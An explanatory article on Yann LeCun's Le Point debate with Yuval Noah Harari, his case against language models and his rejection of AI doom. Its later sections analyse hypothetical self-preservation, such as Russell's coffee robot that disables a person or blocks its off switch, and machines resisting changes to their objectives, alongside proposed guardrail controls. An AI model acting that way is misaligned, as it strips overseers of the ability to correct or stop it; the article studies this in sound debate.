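# Guillaume Grallet's Le Point interviews with Yann LeCun and LeCun's rejection of AI doom

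## Grallet, LeCun and what Le Point published

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who did early work on the neural networks behind modern AI. He rejects the idea that AI will destroy or subjugate humanity. Guillaume Grallet, technology and science editor of the French weekly news magazine Le Point, has presented LeCun's views to its general readers. The magazine's fullest account of those views is a debate that Grallet and his colleague Héloïse Pons ran in spring 2023 between LeCun and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of the best-seller *Sapiens*. LeCun told Le Point that pausing AI research would be pointless, that future machines would not want to dominate people, and that AI had to be open.

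"AI doom" is an informal name for the outcome LeCun rejects. Researchers usually call it existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Lost jobs, forged videos and manipulated elections are serious harms, but they are existential only if they lead to one of those two outcomes. Much of the Le Point debate concerns lesser harms like these.

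The systems under discussion were mostly large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT. La Vie des idées (2026), a French online review, defines them as programs that produce text after learning, from immense quantities of writing, to predict the most likely continuation of a string of characters. To write an answer, an LLM predicts a short piece of text, adds it to the existing text, and predicts again from the longer text. Engineers call this "autoregressive", a word LeCun used in Le Point without explaining it. Developers often train the model further to follow instructions, reason and use tools, and these versions are also called LLMs.

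### Grallet and his magazine

Besides working at Le Point, Grallet wrote *Pionniers* ("Pioneers"), a book published by Grasset in Paris. A group of journalists who had left the weekly L'Express founded Le Point in 1972 as a competitor. It is now one of the three main French news magazines, with L'Express and Le Nouvel Obs. Artémis, the investment company of the billionaire François Pinault, has owned it since 1997. The magazine is conservative but not aligned with a party. Its circulation fell from about 444,000 in 2007 to below 290,000 by 2020, still well above that of Le Nouvel Obs.

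Le Point covers technology as one subject among many. Its issue of 7 March 2024 had articles on the far-right politicians Marine Le Pen and Jordan Bardella, property funds and biotechnology companies, as well as one on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Its readers follow politics and business, and they don't need to know how a neural network works to read the magazine. Grallet and Pons wrote for these readers, so they explained that the Turing Award is the Nobel Prize of computer science and began by asking LeCun and Harari to define intelligence.

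Le Point also published other views of AI in the same months. On 27 June 2023 its website carried *Oublions l'« intelligence artificielle » !*, a column by the roboticist Raja Chatila and other academics. The headline urged readers to forget the term "artificial intelligence". Grallet may also have written about LeCun on other occasions, so the debate may not be all that Le Point has printed about him.

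### LeCun's career

LeCun was born near Paris in 1960, took his doctorate there in 1987, and spent a year in Toronto as a researcher under Geoffrey Hinton. In 1988 he joined Bell Labs in New Jersey, where he developed convolutional neural networks to recognise images. These networks apply the same small learned filters at every position in a picture, so they can detect a stroke or an edge wherever it appears. An early use was reading bank cheques. LeCun moved to New York University in 2003. In 2018 he shared the Turing Award with Hinton and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

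According to TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a profile from his years at Meta, critics mocked these ideas for decades before they became the basis of generative AI. His supporters can fairly point to this record when he again disagrees with many of his peers. But it does not settle much about existential risk, because Hinton and Bengio have the same record and came to the opposite view. A forum post, *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, calls LeCun the only one of the three "godfathers of AI" who does not acknowledge the risks of advanced AI.

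Facebook, now Meta, hired LeCun in 2013 to set up and direct its AI research laboratory. He later became the company's chief AI scientist while keeping his university post, and he held both positions when he spoke to Le Point. In November 2025 he confirmed that he was leaving Meta, and he discussed the departure with Melissa Heikkilä of the Financial Times over a meal in Paris (*Computer scientist Yann LeCun*). He then co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, whose chief executive is Alex LeBrun. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists LeCun as executive chairman of AMI Labs and professor at New York University.

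AMI Labs works on world models, learned models that predict how a situation will change, including in response to one's own actions. In March 2026 it announced that it had raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. At the time of the debate in 2023, LeCun worked for a company with a commercial stake in how open AI would be, and he now chairs one whose business depends on there being something better than language models. This doesn't make his arguments wrong, but a reader should know who employed him when he made them.

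LeCun is celebrated in France. The president made him a knight of the Legion of Honour in 2023, and French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* describes a "hometown-hero welcome" at VivaTech, the Paris technology fair, where he attacked the industry's faith in language models. His view of doom has not softened. A Developpez.com article, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, reports that he has no fear of human extinction and thinks Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is deluding himself about it. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, LeCun responded that an AI still unable to drive was a funny sort of superintelligence. He made none of these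 later remarks in Le Point.

### The debate of spring 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the open letter that prompted the debate. It asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model at the time. Harari signed it. Grallet and Pons described the signatories as nearly 30,000 researchers, but they also included the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak.

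French readers had already read about the letter elsewhere, sometimes in more alarmed terms than its own. On 6 April the weekly Courrier international published a Wall Street Journal column by Peggy Noonan (2023), translated as *Intelligence artificielle. Cessons de jouer avec le feu !*, in which she doubted that six months would be enough. Le Monde interviewed LeCun and Bengio on 28 April, and Les Echos interviewed Hinton on 4 May. According to Société informatique de France (2023), the French computing society, Bengio feared a loss of control and Hinton had become radically pessimistic, while LeCun told Le Monde that machine intelligence could bring a renaissance and a new Enlightenment. LeCun made almost the same promise in Le Point.

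By early May, a French newspaper reader could have known that the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award disagreed. Le Point instead paired LeCun with Harari. In *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence*, Grallet and Pons (2023) brought the two together by video call between New York and Jerusalem and introduced them as "complete opposites", one a researcher and the other a historian. They wrote that LeCun saw no reason to panic, while Harari feared the collapse of civilisation.

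This made for a lively exchange, and Harari was well placed to talk about how societies absorb new technology. But with a historian as the only critic in the room, a reader could easily conclude that the people who understand the machines are calm and that the worry comes from outside the field. Two things in the article counter that impression. One question begins with the observation that some researchers see AI as a big danger to humanity, and just after the exchange that follows, Le Point linked to a separate article on the five dangers of AI according to Hinton, "one of its pioneers". But nobody put Hinton's reasons to LeCun during the conversation.

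The introduction also says that LeCun saw in the pause letter "only an outcry from doomsayers", the line that best sums up his reputation as an opponent of AI doom. Grallet and Pons wrote that line, and LeCun did not use the word "doomsayers" in the exchange itself. He said there that a slowdown or pause in research would not be useful, and he called the idea of a superintelligent system taking over the moment someone switches it on "ridiculous".

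Grallet and Pons told readers in advance that they could not get LeCun and Harari to agree, but the two men were closer on several points than that suggests. LeCun wanted AI products to be certified and regulated, and said that companies should deploy large systems slowly, under the scrutiny of governments and the public. He accepted that very bad things could happen if the people in control of AI had bad intentions. He had no doubt that machines at least as intelligent as humans would come, though he declined to give a date. He and Harari disagreed about research. LeCun would regulate what companies release and let laboratories carry on, whereas Harari wanted to slow the whole process down so that democracies had time to understand it.

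### What the journalists asked

Grallet and Pons put fourteen questions or prompts to the two men. Three were about intelligence and consciousness, three about democracy, forged images and truth, and two about jobs and inequality. The rest covered the reliability of chatbots, handing decisions to machines, the loss of human control, regulating AI like nuclear technology, immortality and brain implants, and what to teach children.

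The two journalists raised the pause only in a question about deepfakes, which are realistic forged images, video or sound. They asked whether deepfakes endangered democracy and whether that justified a pause. This is a weak version of the case for a pause, because someone can think forged videos are a poor reason to stop research and still think the risk of losing control of a more capable system is a good one. LeCun himself brought up the takeover scenario in order to dismiss it. Harari then returned to the slowness of democratic governments, and no one examined the scenario.

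LeCun made his clearest statement against doom unprompted, near the end of the interview. The journalists had asked whether AI could help humans achieve immortality, and what the two guests thought of Musk's plan to put chips in people's brains. LeCun talked about medicine, then said that he did not believe in the science-fiction scenario in which AI eliminates humanity, and that future AIs "will serve us and have no desire to dominate humanity". Neither the journalists nor Harari asked him how he knew this. He went on to discuss implants for sight and hearing, and the next question was about children's education.

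Harari had come close to such a challenge earlier. Asked whether humans were already losing control, he brought up the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving a machine a goal that produces what its makers intend. He argued that Facebook's algorithm, built to increase traffic, had spread hatred because hatred keeps people engaged, although no manager had told it to. LeCun replied that this description would have been accurate around 2015, and that Facebook had since completely redesigned its ranking system. That answers the charge against Facebook, but not the question of whether people could make the same sort of correction to a much more capable machine. The conversation then moved on to nuclear weapons.

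Not all of Harari's fears would count as existential. His main examples were the end of democratic conversation, digital dictatorships worse than the Soviet Union, and a new round of religious wars fought with AI and nuclear bombs. In most of these, people use AI against other people, so LeCun's denial that machines will want to dominate does not apply to those cases. On these, he replied that countries which use AI for control would fall behind technologically. Harari called this wishful thinking and pointed to Nazi Germany's lead in rockets and jet aircraft.

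Grallet did not ask about Meta's commercial interest. Le Point did not hide it, since the headline and introduction made LeCun's employer clear and LeCun himself brought up Facebook's dealings with governments. But when LeCun said that ChatGPT might become dangerous because it was closed, he was criticising a competitor's product, and it would have been natural to ask what Meta stood to gain from openness. Grallet instead asked whether a mostly accurate assistant is more dangerous than one that often makes things up. Le Point did pay attention to competition between nations, since two of the other articles it linked to were about French challengers to ChatGPT, one of them the start-up Mistral.

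### The state of the text

The debate circulates in an English version that a user of the code-sharing site GitHub posted on 18 May 2023, so Le Point had published it by then. The copy keeps the two journalists' byline, the French spacing before question marks and six links to related French articles, which suggests that the user copied it from Le Point's site rather than translating it privately. One link probably gives the French headline, "Intelligence artificielle : le débat choc et inédit Harari-Le Cun" (roughly "the explosive, never-before-seen debate").

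The English text contains errors, several of which look like mishearings. It quotes LeCun as saying that AI could remove "his speech" from social networks, where he presumably said "hate speech". A remark about China worrying over "controlling immigration" makes more sense as "controlling information". Such mistakes arise when someone transcribes spoken English, which suggests that the text is otherwise close to what LeCun said on the call.

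In the GitHub copy of his answer on the pause, LeCun opposes a slowdown in research because "I don't think that pauses any danger". He almost certainly said "poses". Read that way, he was telling Le Point's readers that the research itself was not dangerous, which is a much stronger claim than that a pause would be impractical.

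## Why LeCun says language models will not reach human-level AI

When Grallet and Pons asked for a definition of intelligence, LeCun said it means perceiving a situation, planning a response and acting to achieve a goal. Harari called it the ability to solve problems, with examples ranging from single-celled organisms looking for food to humans flying to the moon.

ChatGPT already had some intelligence in 2023 by Harari's definition, because it solved problems. LeCun's definition is harder for a language model to meet. A program that only continues a text perceives only text, does not compare courses of action before it writes, and does nothing except write. Part of his criticism therefore follows from his definition. But engineers can connect a language model to a camera, a web browser or a robot, and only experiments can settle whether it then plans well. LeCun also applied his definition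 loosely, telling Le Point that a Go program and a system that drives a car already counted as intelligent, although each does only one thing.

### What he told Le Point about language models

LeCun discussed LLMs mainly when asked about chatbots that make things up. He said they were very good writing assistants but not reliable sources of information. He compared them to the driver assistance of the time, which worked fairly well on the motorway but required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Users of a language model, he said, should likewise keep their hands on the keyboard, because it "could say stupid things". The models had accumulated an enormous amount of factual knowledge, which they could "regurgitate", but lacked the common sense people expect of one another.

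He also predicted that the basic design of these systems would change over the next few years, and that they would become easier to steer and control, and factual when the user wanted facts. He expected a lot of progress within two to five years, and said that such systems would eventually be more reliable than any other way of looking for information.

LeCun's forecast of two to five years from the debate covers spring 2025 to spring 2028, so it has not yet run out. Developers have made the systems far more capable since the debate, but mostly by adding to the old design. They still start with a network that predicts the next piece of text. They then train it by reinforcement learning, which has the network try a task many times and strengthens whatever earned a reward, and they give it tools such as a search engine or a program for running code. LeCun was right about the progress, but he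 was right about the design only if these additions amount to a new one.

At VivaTech in 2026, LeCun said that there was "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models, though he granted that they were useful, and superhuman at translation and some coding, French Tech Journal reports. That July, at the technology conference RAISE, he again argued that they were a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He did not say this to Le Point, and even talked there about how to make progress with language models.

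### How a language model writes, and why errors might build up

An LLM predicts text in short pieces called tokens. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software picks one of the likely ones. After "The capital of Australia is", a good model gives "Canberra" a high probability and "Sydney" a lower one. If the software picks "Sydney", the wrong word becomes part of the text the model uses to predict every later token.

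LeCun thinks such errors accumulate. He did not make this argument in Le Point, but he has put it as a formula in lectures since 2023. If each token has the same probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and an answer never recovers once it is off course, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time.

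These assumptions are doubtful. Many tokens are harmless choices of wording, and a model can write that it has made a mistake and then correct it. Checking multiple attempts helps even more. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%, and a proof-checking program can identify a correct proof.

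In a 2026 conversation he published with James Manyika, a senior Google executive, LeCun discussed this remedy, in which an LLM produces many candidate answers and a second network rates them and selects the best. He called this a "very primitive form" of search and said that such systems were no longer "pure" LLMs. He objects that a pure LLM produces one token after another without ever searching for an answer, and that no part of it compares possible answers with the goal.

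### What he would build instead

Predicting the next token works because the vocabulary is finite, so a network can give every token a probability. Video has too many possible images to list. Even for a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 points, each with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits. Most of the detail is also unpredictable. Someone who sees a glass slide off a table knows that it will probably break, but cannot know where each splinter will land. A network that has to predict every point of the next image must guess the position of every splinter.

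LeCun's answer is JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). One network, the encoder, turns what the system observes into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes it abstractly. A second network, the predictor, uses the summary of the present to predict the summary of what comes next. During training, the system compares this prediction with the encoder's summary of what actually happened and adjusts both networks to reduce the difference. The encoder can leave out details such as the splinters because the training doesn't require it to keep them. But it could also give every scene the same summary, which would make prediction trivial. Engineers call this collapse, and they add a training condition to keep the summaries informative.

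LeCun told Manyika that scientists work the same way. They can use the gas law to predict pressure from temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules, and the paths of the planets became much simpler to predict once astronomers placed the Sun at the centre.

A JEPA becomes what LeCun calls a world model when its predictor also receives, as input, an action the machine might take. To plan, the machine searches for a sequence of actions that the model predicts will lead to a goal state. It can do this in situations it has never met, whereas LeCun thinks a pure LLM needs training for every kind of situation it may face. Developers can pay experts to write model answers to common questions, but they can't prepare for all the rare ones, and a system that had seemed clever can look stupid when it gets one of those.

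While still at Meta, LeCun outlined this design in the abstract of a lecture at the Collège de France in Paris. He called autoregressive language models insufficient and proposed a machine built around a hierarchy of JEPAs, in which higher levels make longer-term, less detailed predictions. The machine's objectives would include guardrails. The design is still largely a research programme. LeCun admitted to Manyika that learning from video had proved much harder than learning from text, and AMI Labs aims to show that machines can learn from video.

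### The four-year-old and the internet

LeCun often supports the case for video with a calculation about a small child. *Le niveau d'un enfant de 4 ans* (Bada, 2026) reports the version that circulated in December 2026. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion words, nearly all the usable public text online, which comes to about 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 2 megabytes per second to the brain. Over those 57.6 million seconds, the child has received about 115 terabytes. LeCun concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

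The calculation does show that there are large sources of data besides text. A child takes in as much data through the eyes in four years as a language model gets from the whole web, and developers who have run short of text could find plenty more data in video.

LeCun's calculation cannot show that a machine needs this visual data. Terabytes measure the volume of data rather than how much there is to learn from it, and most of what a child sees in one second is almost the same as what it saw the second before. Children who are born blind receive none of these 115 terabytes and still learn to talk, reason and plan. The calculation also leaves out how evolution has shaped the brain a child starts with. It also weakens the common complaint that language models need vastly more data than a child does. They do need vastly more words, but by LeCun's count of bytes the two amounts of data are about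 equal.

The calculation also does not apply directly to the leading systems of 2026, which train on images as well as text. LeCun's more direct evidence is a list of machines that do not yet exist. Bada reports that he named a car that can drive itself anywhere, a household robot that clears the table, and a machine with the abilities of a cat.

### The study of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 LeCun and Randall Balestriero, a researcher at Brown University and AMI Labs, posted a study that directly compares the two ways of learning. They measured something narrower than the French press suggested. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, the two men claimed to show that a small, well-fed model forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size.

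Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, started from an earlier finding that vision models and language models organise the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. They asked which training method brings a text model into line with a vision model fastest. Their own text model was small, with 109 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and it never saw an image. They trained it on the texts that accompany 940 million web images, in three versions:

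- The first learned to give similar embeddings to different descriptions of the same image. Balestriero and LeCun call these descriptions "good views".
- The second learned to match two damaged copies of a single text, or "bad views".
- The third learned to predict the next token, as an LLM does.

Each text model was scored on 1,024 images with captions. For each caption, the test lists the ten other captions that the text model places closest to it. For each image, it lists the ten other images that DINOv2, a vision model, places closest. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear in both lists. Random lists would score about 0.01.

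| Text model | Parameters | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, good views | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (language model) | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B (language model) | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| JEPA, bad views | 109 million | 0.088 |

The good-view model also learned faster, needing 21.6 million training samples to reach the score that next-token prediction reached with 900 million. In a smaller test on photographs with human captions, next-token prediction hardly improved when Balestriero and LeCun gave it pairs of captions of the same image. So the JEPA's advantage came from how it used the pairs, not just from having them.

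This is good evidence that next-token prediction is a slow way to learn which scenes resemble each other. The comparison with the big language models is weaker evidence, because an image-captioning program wrote two of the three texts for each image, so the small model learned indirectly from a system that had processed the pictures. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced those captions with paraphrases made from text alone, the score in a smaller run fell from 0.107 to 0.060. They acknowledge this limit. It does not affect the comparison between the three small models, because all three were trained on the same texts.

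The score does not measure reasoning, which matters more for the question of human-level AI. A model can match DINOv2 on which photographs are similar and still be unable to add. The JEPAs in the study were also not world models, because they compared two embeddings directly, with no predictor between them and no actions. Balestriero and LeCun say their analysis does not cover JEPAs that predict the results of actions.

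They also proved a theorem that, under certain conditions, JEPAs trained separately on images and on text learn the same representation, apart from a rotation. Other researchers soon questioned how widely the theorem applies. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, showed that if both observations in a training pair come from exactly the same state of the world, very different encoders can all be perfect solutions, so two of them need not agree. Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, found counterexamples for a method of preventing collapse similar to the one used in the experiments. Balestriero and LeCun had assumed the key condition in that case without proving it. These criticisms do not undermine the measurements, which Li accepts as evidence that better pairs give better agreement.

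### The Riemann hypothesis and the driving test

Less than a month after the study, Levent Alpoge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Alpoge wrote that he guided the AI through the proof and Claude then "began to leave me in awe" (Giella, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, 2026). Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, responded that superintelligence was arriving soon and that humans might lose control of it.

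LeCun then made his remark about a funny sort of superintelligence that still cannot drive. Reports differ on whom he was answering. Imperatrice contrasts the remark with Wang's warning, while Andhrajyothy (2026), a Telugu-language news site, presents it as a jab at Elon Musk for saying that superintelligence had arrived.

The reply is fair as a point about the word "superintelligence", which usually means something better than humans at nearly everything, and most adults can learn to drive in a few months. But it does not make the proof less of an achievement. The premise is also too broad. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, and LeCun himself cited a system that drives a car as an example of machine intelligence in Le Point. But no car can drive anywhere, in any conditions, without human help.

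Mathematics is also the field where his theory leaves AI the most room to succeed. He had told Manyika that a machine can run programs and check proofs, so a system that produces them can rate its own work and learn from the result. That argument implies that AI would do well in mathematics before it could load a dishwasher. At VivaTech a few months earlier, by French Tech Journal's account, he had described LLMs as a means of spreading knowledge, not generating it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to reconcile with that claim, because it is new knowledge.

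Two other results are more direct evidence about planning and acting. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like worlds where the player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every world and the best models scored under 1%. By November the foundation had verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

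The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The rise was very fast, but the agent still fell short on more than half of the projects, so LeCun's advice about hands on the keyboard is not yet out of date.

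ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing LeCun's definition, because the player has to perceive a situation, plan and act towards a goal in an unfamiliar world. The scores are strong evidence against the claim that systems built on language models cannot do this. They do not refute his point about the physical world, because the games use coarse grids of coloured squares, without the noise and detail of video.

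### What would count against him

LeCun can say that none of these systems is an LLM in his sense, because they search, check their work and use tools, and reinforcement learning has changed what the network does. By his own account, a system that generates many answers and selects among them is not an LLM. This defence is consistent, but if "LLM" means only a network that writes one token after another without searching or checking, his claim may well be true and yet no longer be about the systems that the leading companies build. And if a system stops counting as an LLM whenever it succeeds, no result could be evidence against his claim.

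LeCun sometimes means more than language models in the narrow sense. At VivaTech he attacked the industry's whole strategy and predicted that the following year there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center", as Dario Amodei calls it. That prediction covers whatever the companies build, including the tools and training. It could be proved wrong, at least if people agree beforehand on what counts as a genius.

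The fairest test would use current systems, which first learn to predict text, usually along with images, and then train by reinforcement. LeCun would be wrong if such a system, without a separate world model of the kind he proposes, could drive in a city it had never seen or do the housework in an unfamiliar home. He would also be wrong if one could take over most remote office work, which many people would count as human-level AI even without a body. He would be right if progress on such tasks stalled while machines built around a JEPA mastered them. The October study falls far short of this test because it did not involve any planning with a JEPA.

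Even if LeCun is right about language models, that would not rule out existential risk. He told Le Point that he had no doubt machines at least as intelligent as humans would come, and he repeated this to Manyika, so his disagreement with the industry is about how and when they will be built. The machines he proposes would pursue goals by predicting the effects of their actions and choosing the ones that work, which is the kind of machine that people who fear a loss of control have in mind.

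## Why LeCun says smarter machines will not dominate people

LeCun told Le Point that he expects machines to become at least as intelligent as humans, so his rejection of doom does not rest only on the limits of language models. He also has to explain why people would stay in charge of machines smarter than they are.

In the debate, LeCun made this future sound pleasant by saying everyone would have something like a staff of people smarter than they are. He had managed industrial research and taught at a university, and he said he tried to work only with people smarter than himself. In a later discussion with Manyika, he said AI systems would be like diligent research assistants and "we will still be their boss". But a professor can direct smarter students partly because they share most of the professor's values and live under the same laws, and a machine would have neither restraint unless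 someone built it in.

His argument in Grallet and Pons is scattered over several answers and comes to four claims:

- Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate.
- No system will take over the world the moment someone switches it on.
- Companies should deploy large systems slowly and under supervision.
- When a system has bad effects, its makers measure them and correct it, as Facebook did with its feed.

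### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun gave Le Point no reason for saying that future machines would not want to dominate, but he has given reasons elsewhere. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that gives animals the impulse to dominate. He told TIME in January 2024 that humans have this impulse because they are a social species with a hierarchy, while orangutans, which are clever but solitary, have no use for it. The interviewer replied that this was why humans, not orangutans, were the dominant species.

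LeCun is right that intelligence and ambition are different things. A chess program can beat every human player without wanting to rule them. But people took over orangutans' forests to get timber and farmland, which required no urge to dominate orangutans. A commenter in *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a forum discussion of one of LeCun's posts, makes a similar point about animals, whose dominant behaviour is often a means of getting mates or food. So a machine with no drive to dominate could still take control if that helped it achieve something else.

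### Slow deployment and second chances

The instant takeover that LeCun called "ridiculous" is easier to dismiss than a gradual loss of control, in which people hand more and more decisions to machines over years. When Grallet and Pons asked about this gradual loss, LeCun answered that machines already make most decisions, though not very important ones, such as how to order search results. He compared algorithms to a knife, which can be used to cook or kill, and said that users determine what algorithms do because the algorithms adapt to their wishes.

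Harari replied that a knife cannot decide whether to kill someone or save a life in surgery, whereas AI is the first tool that could replace people in making decisions. LeCun had partly conceded this by saying that machines already make many decisions. They disagreed about whether machines would come to make the important ones too, which the knife comparison does not settle.

LeCun was describing how companies ought to deploy AI, but they may not do so. In the same answer, he told a discouraging story about Facebook, which had asked several democratic governments to define acceptable content. Only the French government responded, and the discussions that followed led to no law. Harari took this as evidence for his call to slow down.

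Harari also doubted that people would always be able to correct their mistakes. Industrial societies went through Nazism, communism and two world wars before they learned to do better, he said, and they survived because their technology was too weak to destroy everyone. With stronger technology, there might be "no way back". Similarly, he said, Facebook's engineers could change its algorithm, but nobody could undo an election it had influenced.

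LeCun's method of measuring and correcting works when people notice the harm in time and can still change the system. Facebook's feed met both conditions because it could not hide what it was doing or stop an engineer from rewriting it. According to French Tech Journal, LeCun gave email as another example at VivaTech in 2026, saying that it brought spam and scams, which people also fixed. People had years to improve spam filters because no single message could do irreparable damage. Neither example is much evidence that the method would work on a machine able to plan ways to evade its makers' control.

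### Printing presses, cars and bombs

LeCun answered that Harari's warning could apply to every technological revolution. The printing press, he said, tore European society apart in the early 16th century, but it also brought the Enlightenment, science and democracy. Harari said that it had also fuelled wars of religion and imperialism, and had never been powerful enough to destroy humanity. The comparison shows that a technology can do terrible harm and still leave people better off, but not that people will survive every such technology, since only survivors can make the comparison.

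LeCun also pointed out that a car is more powerful than its owner, and nobody feels threatened by it. That is because the driver chooses where it goes. The machines LeCun wants to build would work out their own way to reach a goal, so their owners would have to trust the method as well as the goal.

When Grallet and Pons asked whether AI needed the same regulation as nuclear power, LeCun named two differences. AI takes huge resources to create but anyone can use it afterwards, and its designers mean it to make people smarter, whereas nuclear weapons are designed to kill. The first difference is hardly reassuring, since governments can guard a few thousand warheads more easily than software that anyone can use. Good intentions are not enough either, since Facebook spread hatred without its managers meaning it to. Harari added that an atom bomb, unlike AI, cannot decide how to use itself.

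### The robot that fetches coffee

The most important objection to LeCun concerns instrumental goals, which a system pursues only because they help with another goal. The objection applies even if a machine has no desire for power. LeCun debated it on Facebook in 2019 with Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

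Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables that person. Suppose the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 1% chance that the person will switch it off on the way. Its average score is 0.99 if it just goes for the coffee and 1 if it disables the person first, so a robot that maximises its score will press the button. Russell stressed that the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to do this.

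LeCun thought that "simple terms in the objective" would prevent this. In the example, the designers could subtract 0.5 from the score for disabling a person:

| Plan | Average score without the penalty | Average score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the coffee | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disable the person, then fetch the coffee | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Block the off switch, then fetch the coffee | 1.00 | 1.00 |

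The penalty deters the robot from killing, but the robot now does best by blocking its off switch, which the designers forgot to penalize. Zador had mentioned a similar plan, a force field around the switch, as a harmless alternative to killing. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is another outcome he wants to avoid. The designers can add a second penalty, but they may not think of every such plan before a smarter machine finds one they missed.

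LeCun also said that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a single errand, but not of a job that never ends, such as running a company. He said that only incompetent designers would leave out a way to add new terms to the objective later. But a machine pursuing its present objective has a reason to prevent such a change, just as it has a reason to prevent someone from switching it off. As a last resort, he proposed a second machine built solely to neutralise the first, which he compared to the police. That could help, but only if the second machine's objective is right.

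LeCun also asked why anyone would be so stupid as to build a car without brakes. Russell answered with LeCun's favourite example, Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks because they were the wrong objective. A capable company, he argued, had therefore already given a very powerful system a bad goal. LeCun called the episode unremarkable, since people correct bad side effects when they appear. He agreed that designing good objectives is hard and that nobody can predict all their consequences. But he rejected the idea that people might accidentally build a system that had a bad objective, could not be modified and was powerful enough to threaten humanity.

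Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not when human survival was at stake. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, thought both sides should have debated how likely seeking power is to be a machine's best strategy. This is a fair criticism of Russell as well as LeCun. The coffee robot example shows that a harmless goal can produce dangerous behaviour, but not that it usually will.

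### Goals, feelings and fear

In 2019 LeCun said that no AI system was really autonomous and that nobody had a good design for an autonomous one. He compared arguing about such machines to arguing about the sex of angels. By 2022 he had published his own design, and in Le Point he described what machines of this kind would be like.

LeCun told Grallet and Pons that if machines can plan and set goals, they will have the equivalent of feelings, because emotions are often just anticipations of an outcome. A person who expects danger, he said, feels fear, which "motivates us to explore different options to escape the dangerous situation".

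This is hard to reconcile with his assurance, later in the same debate, that future AIs will simply serve people, but nobody there compared the two statements. If a planning machine predicts that someone will switch it off before it finishes its task, it is predicting a bad outcome. By LeCun's account, it would then look for ways to avoid that outcome, as Russell's robot does.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes quotes LeCun's 2022 paper as suggesting built-in drives that resemble pain, hunger and curiosity. For a robot, hunger could mean a low battery. Byrnes argues that such a robot has a reason to secure its own power supply if it suspects that people might not recharge it. This design would give machines part of a survival instinct, even if evolution did not.

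### How guardrail objectives would work

LeCun proposes building safety into how the machine plans. He did not explain this in Le Point, but in slides for a 2023 talk he added a cost module to a machine that plans with a world model. The module rates each plan's predicted result on how well it completes the task and whether it breaks a guardrail. The machine keeps searching for a better plan and acts only on one that satisfies every guardrail.

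The machine minimises the task's cost function subject to constraints on every predicted state. With one guardrail against injuring people and another against interfering with the off switch, the coffee robot's only remaining plan is to fetch the coffee despite a 1% chance of failure.

LeCun contrasts this with language models, which developers train to behave better after building them. Such training makes bad answers less likely but doesn't rule them out. He called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

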